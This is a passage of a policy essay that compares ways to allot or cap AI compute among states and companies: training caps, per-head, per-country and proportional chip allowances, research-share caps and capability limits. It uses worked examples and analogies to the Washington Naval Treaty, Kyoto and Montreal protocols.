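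Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) has a more specific version of this argument. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, accused the front-runners of trying to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University said this could happen without any cap on compute, because established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests but later entrants struggle to. The newspaper also cited Anthropic's recent purchases of computing power, including more than $100 billion committed to Amazon over ten years, as evidence that the company did not intend to slow down. The purchases are weak evidence of bad faith, since Anthropic could obey a training cap and still use the chips to run models and test methods. They do show how much computing power the leader would still have under a training cap.

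The newspaper's experts all agree with its editorial, so their agreement proves little about Chinese opinion. Qi cites a Stanford index that puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart in performance. If that is right, a cap would lock in very little advantage in models, and their complaint is much stronger about chips.

Chinese critics can cite American documents as evidence of an American wish to keep China second. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay asked for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* makes the wish explicit. It argues for selling China more chips than the Biden administration allowed, but with the aim of "maintaining a fixed, favorable compute advantage". American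 officials would do this by pegging the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own.

The official response was milder. Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo neither accepted nor rejected a limit. Xi Jinping had set out the broader position in Shanghai in July, when he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned of new "historical injustices", DW reported. The ministry summarized Xi's speech and announced that 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on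 July 17, 2026*, 2026). The summary covers training places, application centers and weather warnings for developing countries, but does not mention a cap.

Two less formal statements address limits more directly. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in late August a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the United States must prove that its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before substantive talks can take place. This is a demand for formal equality, and a US government could meet it without giving up any chips. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gao wanted regulation to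 make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. If Gao's view prevails in Beijing, China would refuse a low cap, even one that narrowed the American lead.

### The American fear that China will catch up

American officials object to a slowdown for nearly the opposite reason. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead, according to Reuters reports that Qi cites. Castillo and Chan quote President Trump making a similar point, that "whoever wins AI, wins".

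This reflects a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) gains a permanent strategic advantage. Graylin describes and partly disputes that belief in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. A leader that holds it should worry about any rule that reduces its lead, even one that leaves it ahead, and a follower that holds it should fear a rule that keeps it behind. Leader could therefore reject the 10^25 cap because the ratio falls to 3 to 1, and Challenger could reject it because the ratio is still not 1 to 1.

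But much of the American argument concerns a slowdown that China does not join. Amodei called this the "toughest dilemma" of the September proposal in an interview that Qi cites. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on when a pause between the United States and China could hold, distinguishes restraint by one country, which leaves it exposed, from restraint by both, which benefits each of them. Johnson's objection has force against a unilateral moratorium, but it has force against a common cap only if China cheats or the United States would rather keep a 30-to-1 lead than share a lower risk.

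Even a unilateral slowdown might help China less than Johnson fears. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from American ones. They can distill American models, which means training their own models on the answers, or steal models and algorithms. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. Copying alone brings a follower level at most, so this reply works best against the fear that China will overtake the United States. It is less reassuring about a follower that can do original research. *Agreements Have a Clock* also warns that domestic pacing rules can raise global risk.

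According to the same paper, an agreement breaks down once either country could secretly gain a decisive lead before the other could respond. The size of the starting lead therefore still matters after both sides have signed. Suppose a 12-month lead would be decisive. Under the cap, Leader starts about 7 months ahead, so it could win by gaining about 5 more months through cheating, while Challenger would have to gain about 19. Challenger therefore has good reason to want stricter inspections than Leader does, or a smaller starting gap.

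### Trading throttling for pacing

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten throttling. Throttling means slowing a rival's AI development, and the most obvious American tool for it is control over chips. In the bargain they describe, the United States refrains from throttling and both countries pace their AI development.

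A calculation from another paper shows how the threat could work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two rivals that can either keep to an agreement preserving the existing balance of power or defect and race. Suppose each values winning at about 1.5 times the existing balance, and defecting first gives at most a 75 percent chance of winning. The paper finds that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both in the agreement. A simple formula gives nearly the same result. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, a state gains by defecting when

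(1 − *c*) × *p* × *v* > 1

Here *c* is the chance of catastrophe, *p* is the defector's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, and *v* is the value of winning divided by the value of the existing balance. If *c* is 10 percent and *p* is 75 percent, defecting is worthwhile when *v* exceeds about 1.48.

The paper assumes that both rivals value the existing balance fairly highly, but a state stuck in second place may not. If Challenger values it half as much as the paper assumes, *v* rises to 3. With the same 75 percent chance of winning, Challenger would keep to the deal only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 56 percent. But a follower is unlikely to have such good odds. If its chance of winning is 40 percent, the threshold falls to 17 percent, and at 30 percent Challenger prefers the deal even with no risk of catastrophe.

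Throttling lowers *p*, and a deal that gives China room to catch up would lower *v*. Goldstein and Salib's premise implies that the United States needs to do both. A threat might get China to sign a deal that leaves it second, but China would want to leave as soon as its odds improved.

Recent evidence suggests that throttling hurts, at least for a while. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reported that Tencent had announced a delay to its next AI model, and that Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year before recovering its earlier pace in 2028. Experts in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the controls were restricting access in the short term but also giving Beijing more reason to speed up its own chipmaking. If Alibaba's forecast is a fair guide, American leverage may peak in 2027,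 and every year of throttling reduces what the United States can offer to sell or threaten to withhold.

A threat to cut off supplies is also weaker when smugglers can replace some of them. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China despite the controls. That is about five times the power of the computing equipment that Cottier and Bye inferred at Huawei's Horinger campus.

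The United States also cannot easily threaten China with restrictions it already imposes. It had restricted chip sales for years before Goldstein and Salib wrote, and it tightened its rules on remote access the month after. It can still threaten further restrictions or offer to lift existing ones, but lifting them would conflict with Amodei's version of pacing, which keeps them. China would also have to trust the United States not to restore the controls once Chinese companies had slowed down. And a public threat to hold China back would seem to confirm what the Global Times had been telling its readers.

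### The Washington Naval Treaty

Some of this suspicion comes from earlier arms control. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls mentioning US-Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is one remark by an unnamed person, and the Soviet Union collapsed for many reasons besides arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better test because its parties openly negotiated over who would come second.

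The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States were allowed 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also limited every new capital ship to 35,000 tons, whichever country built it. This equal limit on ship size did not stop the United States from having five tons of capital ships for every three of Japan's. A cap on training runs resembles the limit on the size of each ship, while a limit on a country's chips would resemble the limit on total tonnage.

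The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, based the ratios on "existing strength". This sounded neutral, and it let Hughes present a large American sacrifice. The United States offered to scrap 30 capital ships, including 15 under construction on which it had already spent more than $330 million. But the parties had to decide what counted as existing strength. Hughes counted unfinished ships in proportion to how complete they were, which gave the United States credit for its huge building program and put Japan at about 60 percent of American strength. Japan's naval experts objected to counting unfinished ships and argued for 70 percent.

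The difference mattered to Japanese planners because they believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defending one. At 10:7 the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just below that threshold, and at 10:6 it would be 1.67 times as strong, well above it.

The sharpest dispute over a single ship concerned the *Mutsu*. Hughes's plan listed the battleship as unfinished and marked it for scrapping. Japan insisted it was already in service, and the Japanese public, including schoolchildren, had helped pay for it. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older ship. In return, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

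Japan eventually accepted 60 percent, for two main reasons. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, judged that Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country, so the real alternative to 60 percent was probably something lower. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made an attack on Japan harder. During the bargaining, American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 10:6 if it had to.

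The settlement lasted longer than one might expect, given that the second-ranked navy resented it. The powers moved their competition to cruisers, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit, and in 1930 they agreed to limit those too. Opposition hardened in the Japanese navy, and in 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same total tonnage for all the leading navies. The United States and Britain refused, arguing that they had more ocean to defend. Japan gave notice that December that it would withdraw, and was free of the treaty at the end of 1936.

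In the naval case, the follower, Japan, asked for an equal cap, and the leaders rejected it because they understood that a common ceiling on total fleet size would let Japan catch up. This counts against the complaint that equal caps always favor the leader, but only for caps that cover the whole quantity that makes a state strong. A cap on training runs alone would not limit a state's total number of chips.

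Governments would almost certainly repeat the quarrel over unfinished ships if an AI treaty used existing strength as its baseline. Data centers take years to build, and companies order chips long before they arrive. Suppose Leader had 5 million chips on order and Challenger 250,000. The ratio between them would be 8 to 1 if only chips in operation counted, and 10 to 1 if orders counted too. Both counts describe existing strength, so each government would have a principled argument for the one it preferred.

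### Where ships and AI differ

Hughes could ask the naval powers to scrap ships because everyone could see whether they had done so. The parties to an AI treaty can close a data center, but they cannot be sure that a model has been destroyed, so they cannot give up past gains as reliably as the naval powers did.

Distance also protected Japan, and it has no clear equivalent in AI. A fleet 60 percent as large as its rival's could defend Japan's home waters, particularly when the enemy had no strong base nearby. A state with 60 percent of its rival's AI capability might have no comparable protection against cyberattacks, which can start anywhere.

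A lead in AI hardware also fades faster than a lead in ships. Capital ships under the naval treaty were generally expected to serve for 20 years, while an AI chip is out of date within a few. If Leader stopped buying chips, its advantage in 2026 hardware would be worth little by the early 2030s. But Leader makes its own replacements, while Challenger has to import half of its replacements, so control of chip production may preserve Leader's position better than the stock it holds when the treaty begins.

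The most important difference from battleships is that AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. A state with eight times the chips can run eight times as many of these systems on research. If a treaty capped the size of training runs but not this research, Leader could use its extra chips to develop better methods, and then use those methods to train better models under the same cap.

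## What changes if compute is allotted per person, per country or by present share?

A ceiling on each state's total chips would also cover the research that a cap on training runs misses, but drafters would have to decide how many chips each state may hold. They could allot chips by population, equally among countries, or in proportion to what each state already has. Allotting them by population would take away most of the leading state's computing power, while using present holdings would keep the ratio of its chips to other states' chips unchanged.

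### Three formulas

Suppose a treaty allows *T* chips in the whole world. The world now has *H* chips, *P* people and *n* states. For a state with *h* chips and *p* people, the three rules give these allowances:

- Equal per head: *T* × *p* / *P*
- Equal per country: *T* / *n*
- By present share: *T* × *h* / *H*

The present-share rule amounts to cutting every state's holdings by the same percentage. Climate negotiators call it grandfathering.

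The three invented states have a total of 11.3 million chips and 1,750 million people. In the table, the two equal-share rules keep the total at 11.3 million chips, while the uniform cut halves it.

| | Leader | Challenger | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held now | 10 million | 1.25 million | 50,000 |
| Equal per head | 1.94 million (81% cut) | 9.04 million (7.2 times as many) | 320,000 (6.5 times as many) |
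| Equal per country | 3.77 million (62% cut) | 3.77 million (3 times as many) | 3.77 million (75 times as many) |
| Uniform 50% cut | 5 million | 625,000 | 25,000 |

Equal shares per person would give Challenger almost 5 times as many chips as Leader. Equal shares per country would give Importer one chip for every 13 people and Challenger one for every 370. The uniform cut would keep the ratios between countries the same, so Leader would still have 8 times as many chips as Challenger and 200 times as many as Importer. Of the three rules, only the uniform cut would take chips away from Importer.

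An allowance permits a country to hold chips but doesn't supply them. Under the per-head rule, Leader would have to retire or sell 8.06 million chips, the same number that Challenger and Importer would need to fill their allowances. If Leader destroyed them instead, Challenger and Importer would stay at their present holdings until somebody sold them more, and the world total would fall by 71 percent to 3.24 million. Challenger imports half its chips and Importer all of them, so a generous allowance might be of little use to either without a supplier.

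The rules also differ in how low the world total must be before each state would have to give up chips. The next table gives these thresholds.

| | Leader | Challenger | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per head | 58.3 million | 1.56 million | 1.75 million |
| Equal per country | 30 million | 3.75 million | 150,000 |
| By present share | 11.3 million | 11.3 million | 11.3 million |

Under equal shares per person, Leader would lose chips even if the treaty allowed five times the world's present total. Challenger would lose none until the treaty cut that total by 86 percent. A limit starts to bind all three states at the same time only under the present-share rule.

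### Who would gain in the real world

Because the example has only three states, most of what Leader loses goes to Challenger. The real world has about 8.2 billion people, most of whom live outside the United States, China and Europe. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of global AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Their shares of world population are about 4, 17 and 5.5 percent.

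Equal shares per head would therefore cut American compute by roughly 95 percent, while China and the European Union would gain only slightly. The rest of the world's share would rise from about 5 percent to about 73 percent, including about 18 percent for India. If Parrack's U.S.-to-China ratio of 9 to 1 is closer to the truth, China's present share is nearer 8 percent, and its allowance would be about double that. Either way, China would gain far less than Challenger does, although China would end up with about four times as much compute as the United States.

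Equal shares per country would give each of the 193 members of the United Nations about half a percent. The 27 members of the European Union would together have 14 percent, 27 times the share of the United States. Small states would receive far larger allowances than they could use, which would give foreign companies a reason to build data centers there, much as shipowners register ships under foreign flags.

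### The same quota for India and Switzerland

A US export rule from January 2025 shows what an equal allowance per country can look like. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the Biden administration's last week, required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Australia, could buy chips for use in those countries almost freely. China, Russia and other states under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country got the same default ceiling on chip imports.

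The Bureau, the Commerce Department's export control office, set that ceiling at 790 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, converts this to 49,901 H100-equivalents per country, to last until the end of 2027.

India has about 1.45 billion people and Switzerland about 9 million, and both were in the middle group. The quota came to 34 H100-equivalents per million people in India and about 5,500 per million in Switzerland, a ratio of about 160 to 1. India would have needed a quota of 8 million H100-equivalents to match Switzerland's quota per person.

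If India and Switzerland had pooled their quotas and divided the chips by population, India would have had about 99,200 and Switzerland about 600. Switzerland's share would have been too small even for its existing national supercomputer, Alps, which already had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips.

The Bureau wanted the quota to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, while letting the middle group develop "any AI models short of the frontier". It did not present the quota as a fair share. An equal quota makes some sense for the Bureau's purpose, because a cluster that can train a frontier model is the same size in India as in Switzerland. But the size of the quota looks doubtful, because one developer using a country's whole quota for 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed could have done about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP of training. That is more than the 10^26 FLOP at which, according to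 CSIS, the rule set the frontier.

India also had ways around its quota that would have been less useful to a small country. A government could get its quota doubled by giving Washington security assurances. Any single buyer could import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license. These imports did not count against the quota, so thirty Indian companies could together have bought more in a year than the country's allotment. A company that passed a strict security review could build up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by 2027, also outside the quota, and several such companies could build in the same country. The most populous countries probably have more companies able to use these routes, though it is unknown how many would have passed the review.

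Approved American cloud companies had another route, with limits set as shares of each company's own AI computing power. A company had to keep at least half of that power in the United States and three-quarters in the favored group, and could place at most 7 percent in any one country outside the group. A company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents could put 119,000 in India, more than twice India's own quota, while a company with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. CSIS reports that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have broken the 7 percent limit. Larger rivals could have built the same data centers and stayed well within it.

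The countries with the smallest quota per head did not necessarily have the most to lose. Malaysia, with about 35 million people, had some 40 times India's quota per head, but CSIS ranked Malaysia as the hardest hit, India second, and Brazil as the most affected in Latin America. Malaysia's data centers were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, nearly half of it designed for advanced Nvidia chips. At roughly a kilowatt per H100, the chips in its quota would have used about 50 megawatts. India planned almost as much capacity, but more of it belonged to American cloud companies that had their own permission to build. The ceiling would hardly have affected Yemen, which was in the same group.

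One of CSIS's objections to the rule, about status, applies to any fixed quota. CSIS argued that telling a country "you are not allowed to try" is very different from telling it that it was never going to win, which is what defenders of the rule could say about most of the middle group. That group included Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members and firm supporters of the United States. CSIS expected such countries to move away from American suppliers, perhaps toward China's open models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had stated the opposite aim, that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

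CSIS also objects that the quota would shrink as chips improved, from about 50,000 H100s to 22,000 of the newer B200s. The drop is partly an effect of counting chips, since both quantities have the same total computing power. But a quota fixed until 2027 would have been a falling share of what unrestricted countries could buy, so the middle group would have fallen further behind each year.

None of these predictions was really tested, because the new administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before exporters had to start complying. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

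### Capping a share of each company's compute

The most developed proposal for a proportional limit applies to companies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes capping the percentage of an AI company's compute that it may use to make its models more capable. The company would record every job its chips run, convert the chip-hours into H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

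The restricted category includes training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing training data, and running AI systems internally for any of these purposes. It also includes research that improves both safety and capability, but not pure safety research, serving customers or monitoring for misuse. In the proposal's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute on capabilities before the cap and about 20 percent afterward, with most of the difference going to customers. In the version on their organization's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, by a year.

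If a company has *K* H100-equivalents and the cap is a share *s*, it may use *s* × *K* for capabilities. For two companies with *K*₁ and *K*₂, the ratio of permitted research compute is

(*s* × *K*₁) / (*s* × *K*₂) = *K*₁ / *K*₂

If each company may use the same percentage of its present compute, a stricter cap slows companies without changing their relative size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably a little over 1 million. A 15 percent cap would allow them about 255,000 and 150,000, still about 1.7 to 1. If Leader and Challenger were each one company, they could use 1.5 million and 187,500 chips, still 8 to 1.

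Relative research speed stays the same as well, at least in a simple model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

According to Parrack, a leading US lab has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. With equal labor, the US lab would progress about 1.8 times as fast, with or without a common share cap. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent would slow each company to about 52 percent of its earlier speed. The slowdown could be larger, because AI systems, which also need chips, now do much of the labor.

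A uniform slowdown can still lengthen the leader's advantage in time. If a follower needs six months of full-speed research to reach the leader's current position, it needs eleven and a half months at 52 percent speed. It might catch up faster by copying, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that such spillovers can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A company that instantly understood a rival's new method would still need to train a model with it, which might take three months.

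The cancellation also assumes that both companies used the same share of their compute for capabilities research before the cap. A follower may use a larger share because it has fewer customers or is trying harder to catch up. Suppose the US lab has 3.5 times as much compute as the Chinese lab but uses 40 percent of it for this research, while the Chinese lab uses 80 percent. The gap in research compute is only 1.75 to 1, and a 15 percent cap would widen it to 3.5 to 1. A company that already uses less than 15 percent would not have to cut anything.

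A cap set as a share of a company's compute also rises as the company grows. A firm that had to cut capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute could return to its old amount of research by owning 4.3 times as many chips. If its compute tripled every year, that would take about 16 months. A company with many customers can pay for this growth, but one with few may have no good use for the 85 percent of its compute that it can't use for capabilities research.

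The idea developed from an August proposal by Lifland and colleagues that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on published safety research. They wrote that a compute-based slowdown "would apply to all frontier companies equally". They meant that a government could not easily use it to punish a company it disliked, whereas it could if officials judged each company's risk case by case. That is an advantage, but the largest company could still remain the largest.

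An absolute cap on research compute would affect Leader and Challenger very differently. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes a hard limit on the total compute a company can use for research, with a progressive tax below it. If Leader and Challenger each spent 64 percent of their chips on research, they would use 6.4 million and 800,000 chips. An absolute limit of 800,000 would cut Leader's research compute by 87.5 percent and leave Challenger's unchanged. Capping research at 15 percent of each company's chips would cut both by 77 percent.

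Between rival states, the compute outside the capped share matters for another reason. Lifland and colleagues warn that an international agreement can leave large amounts of compute unused for research, which could fuel very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Under a 15 percent cap, Leader would then have 8.5 million chips to redirect to research and Challenger about 1.06 million, so Challenger would have more to fear from a collapse.

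### Russia's surplus under the Kyoto Protocol

A proportional rule needs a baseline, and the climate treaties show how much the choice can matter. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited each industrialized country's greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to a percentage of its 1990 level. The European Union's limit was 92 percent, Japan's 94 and Russia's 100.

Russia easily met its limit, which had looked demanding for a country that hoped to grow, because Soviet heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. Russian emissions in 2008–2012 were about a third below the baseline. Russia was allowed to emit about 16.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent over those five years, and it had more than 5 billion tonnes to spare. The protocol let Russia sell this surplus, which critics called "hot air" because no climate policy had produced it.

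The 1990 baseline helped other countries too. Germany had just absorbed East Germany, whose factories were closing, and Britain was replacing coal with gas for its own reasons. Several formerly communist countries negotiated even earlier baselines, from before their economies shrank. Poland and Bulgaria used 1988, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987.

Other governments tolerated Russia's surplus partly because they needed Russia to ratify the protocol. It could take effect only if the countries that ratified it accounted for 55 percent of the industrialized world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with 36 percent, refused in 2001, the treaty could not reach that threshold without Russia's 17 percent. Later that year the other parties nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests, and Russia ratified in 2004.

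AI compute is growing quickly almost everywhere, so an early baseline would mostly cut allowances instead of creating surpluses. The cuts would be uneven even if the treaty limited everyone to the same percentage of their baseline holdings. Suppose that two years before the treaty, Leader had 4 million chips and Challenger had 1 million. If both had to return to those levels, Leader would lose 60 percent of its present chips and Challenger 20 percent, and the ratio between them would fall from 8:1 to 4:1. If both instead cut their present holdings by 50 percent, the ratio would stay at 8:1.

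A surplus could still appear if a state lost its supplier. If Leader stopped selling chips to Challenger, and Challenger could replace only half of its chips as they wore out, it would eventually have 625,000 chips but an allowance based on 1.25 million. Unlike Russia's surplus, this one would be worth nothing unless the treaty made allowances tradable.

### Contraction and convergence

India and other developing countries objected to basing allowances on past emissions, because the countries that had polluted most would get the largest ones. In 1990 the average American was responsible for about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the average Indian for less than one. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi argued that the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions belongs equally to everyone. They also distinguished the "survival" emissions of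 poor farmers from the "luxury" emissions of people with cars.

The Global Commons Institute, a small group in London led by Aubrey Meyer, turned the principle into a schedule it called contraction and convergence. World emissions would fall every year (contraction), while national allowances moved from present shares to equal shares per head by an agreed date (convergence). Applied to chips, a state's allowance in a given year would be

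*T* × [(1 − *w*) × *h* / *H* + *w* × *p* / *P*]

The weight *w* rises from 0 at the start to 1 on the convergence date, and the world total *T* can fall at the same time. Halfway through, with *w* at 0.5 and *T* cut by half, Leader would have 2.98 million chips, Challenger 2.57 million and Importer 93,000. Leader would have lost 70 percent of its chips, while Challenger could have doubled its own.

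Challenger's allowance passes Leader's when *w* reaches 0.55, regardless of the world total. On a steady 20-year schedule, that happens about eleven years after the start, and Leader's government could work out the date before signing. A country that falls to second place in emissions loses no power relative to the country in first place, and may welcome the change. Falling to second place in AI chips probably would reduce a country's power, at least if governments are right about the chips' military value.

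The climate version had support from Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which endorsed it in 2000, and from India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, who promised in 2007 that his country's emissions per head would never exceed those of developed countries. Governments never adopted it. The Kyoto Protocol used percentages of past emissions, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. Months before Kyoto, the US Senate had resolved by 95 votes to 0 to oppose any treaty that bound the United States without also setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. Kyoto set no such commitments, and the United States never ratified it.

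### The Montreal Protocol's 0.3 kilograms

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, made more limited use of a per-person figure. It set cuts as percentages of each country's 1986 consumption, but a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its obligations by ten years. Americans were using more than a kilogram each. The per-person figure affected when a country had to start cutting, but all countries eventually had to meet the same target.

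This was generous to populous countries. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have used about 330,000 tonnes a year, roughly as much as the United States was using, and stayed under the threshold. China and India still refused to join at first, because they doubted they could afford the substitutes. Both joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. Industrialized countries stopped nearly all production of the main chemicals by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010.

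A compute treaty could copy the test with a threshold in chips per million people. Leader has about 33,300 per million, Importer 1,000 and Challenger 893. With a threshold of 950, Challenger would get a delay and Importer would not, even though Importer has a twenty-fifth as many chips in total. With a threshold of 2,000, both would get a delay, but Challenger could then expand to 2.8 million chips, more than double its present stock, before it had to comply.

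A ten-year delay was tolerable for refrigerants because a country that kept using the old chemicals gained no lasting advantage and substitutes were getting cheaper. But large language models have existed for less than ten years. Everyone might accept a delay for small states, but Leader would never grant one to its main rival, so a workable test for who qualifies would probably need ceilings on both total chips and chips per head.

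### The case for allowances per head

No one appears to have published a proposal for a per-capita limit on AI compute. The draft treaties use fixed ceilings on training or clusters, and the pacing proposals use shares of a company's compute or absolute limits on it. A per-capita limit is still worth examining, because a country with many people and few chips could propose one as soon as negotiations begin.

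The best argument for equal shares per person seems to be that a treaty limiting compute because of its dangers distributes permission to impose a risk on everybody. No company has paid for that permission, and a peasant in Bihar bears the risk as much as an engineer in California. On this view, ownership of the chips determines who may sell them, but not who may run them in dangerous quantities. This argument is stronger than the one supporters would start with, that compute is a common resource like the atmosphere. The usual reply to that claim is that somebody paid for the chips.

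The risk from chips depends on how they are connected as well as how many there are, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A hundred thousand chips in one cluster can train a model that the same chips could not train in a thousand unconnected server rooms. Redistribution by population would increase the number of states with dangerous clusters. Leader and Challenger already have the roughly 290,000 chips needed for a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP. Importer has only 50,000, but equal shares per person would entitle it to 320,000.

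Population is a better guide to need, though more reliable for some uses than others. The compute for answering questions, tutoring children or reading medical scans should rise roughly with the number of users. But training a model in a national language can take as much compute for five million speakers as for fifty million. A strict per-head rule would therefore be hardest on small countries that want to train their own models, as the Swiss figure of 600 chips suggests.

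People can also use chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security stressed that its 2025 rule put no new restrictions on using AI models through apps and online services, so an Indian hospital could have used an American model even if India had few chips. Fair access might then require guaranteed service but not chips. But the hospital would depend on a foreign company's prices and a foreign government's permission, and many governments want their own chips so they can avoid that dependence.

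The leading state would refuse equal shares per person even if it accepted the moral argument for them. Parrack argues that the United States can safely slow its research because it would keep about nine times China's compute, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. Equal shares per person would remove the advantage that makes the slowdown acceptable. The states that would gain most also have little leverage. Russia could delay the Kyoto Protocol because the treaty could not take effect without it. India could refuse to sign an AI treaty, but the countries that make the chips could agree on one among themselves and still decide how many chips to sell to India.

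## Who is stopped first by a limit on what models can do?

A capability limit stops the most capable developer first, however many chips or people its country has. Followers can keep improving until they reach the same level, so the leader loses its lead in quality. Nobody can measure capability directly, so researchers use two substitutes, a score pooled from many tests and pretraining loss. These two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

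### Three states at a limit of 150

Suppose a treaty limits the capability score to 150, and each of the three invented states gains 10 points a year until it reaches the limit. The scores in brackets are what each state would have reached without the treaty.

| Years from now | Leader | Challenger | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 140 | 110 |
| 1 | 150 (160) | 150 | 120 |
| 2 | 150 (170) | 150 (160) | 130 |
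| 4 | 150 (190) | 150 (180) | 150 |

Leader stops now, Challenger after one year and Importer after four. By the time Importer stops, Leader has given up 40 points of progress, Challenger 30 and Importer none. Without the limit, Leader would have stayed 10 points ahead of Challenger and 40 ahead of Importer. A limit of 170 would delay each stop by two years without changing the order.

Leader could still run more copies of an equally good model, as it could under a training cap, and let each copy work longer on a problem. The extra time complicates the limit because a model usually scores higher when it can use more computation per question. Unless the treaty fixes that amount, a state could pass the test using little computation per question and then run the model with much more.

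### How many tests become one score

A single test soon stops being useful. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an exam for AI models published in 2020. The best model scored 43.9 percent that year, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests instead, using the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues described in their Rosetta Stone paper. The method comes from item response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

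1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. On a test with *D* = 150 and *a* = 0.1, Leader's model would score 50 percent, Challenger's 27 percent and Importer's 2 percent. In practice, analysts start with the scores and use a computer to search for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the results together.

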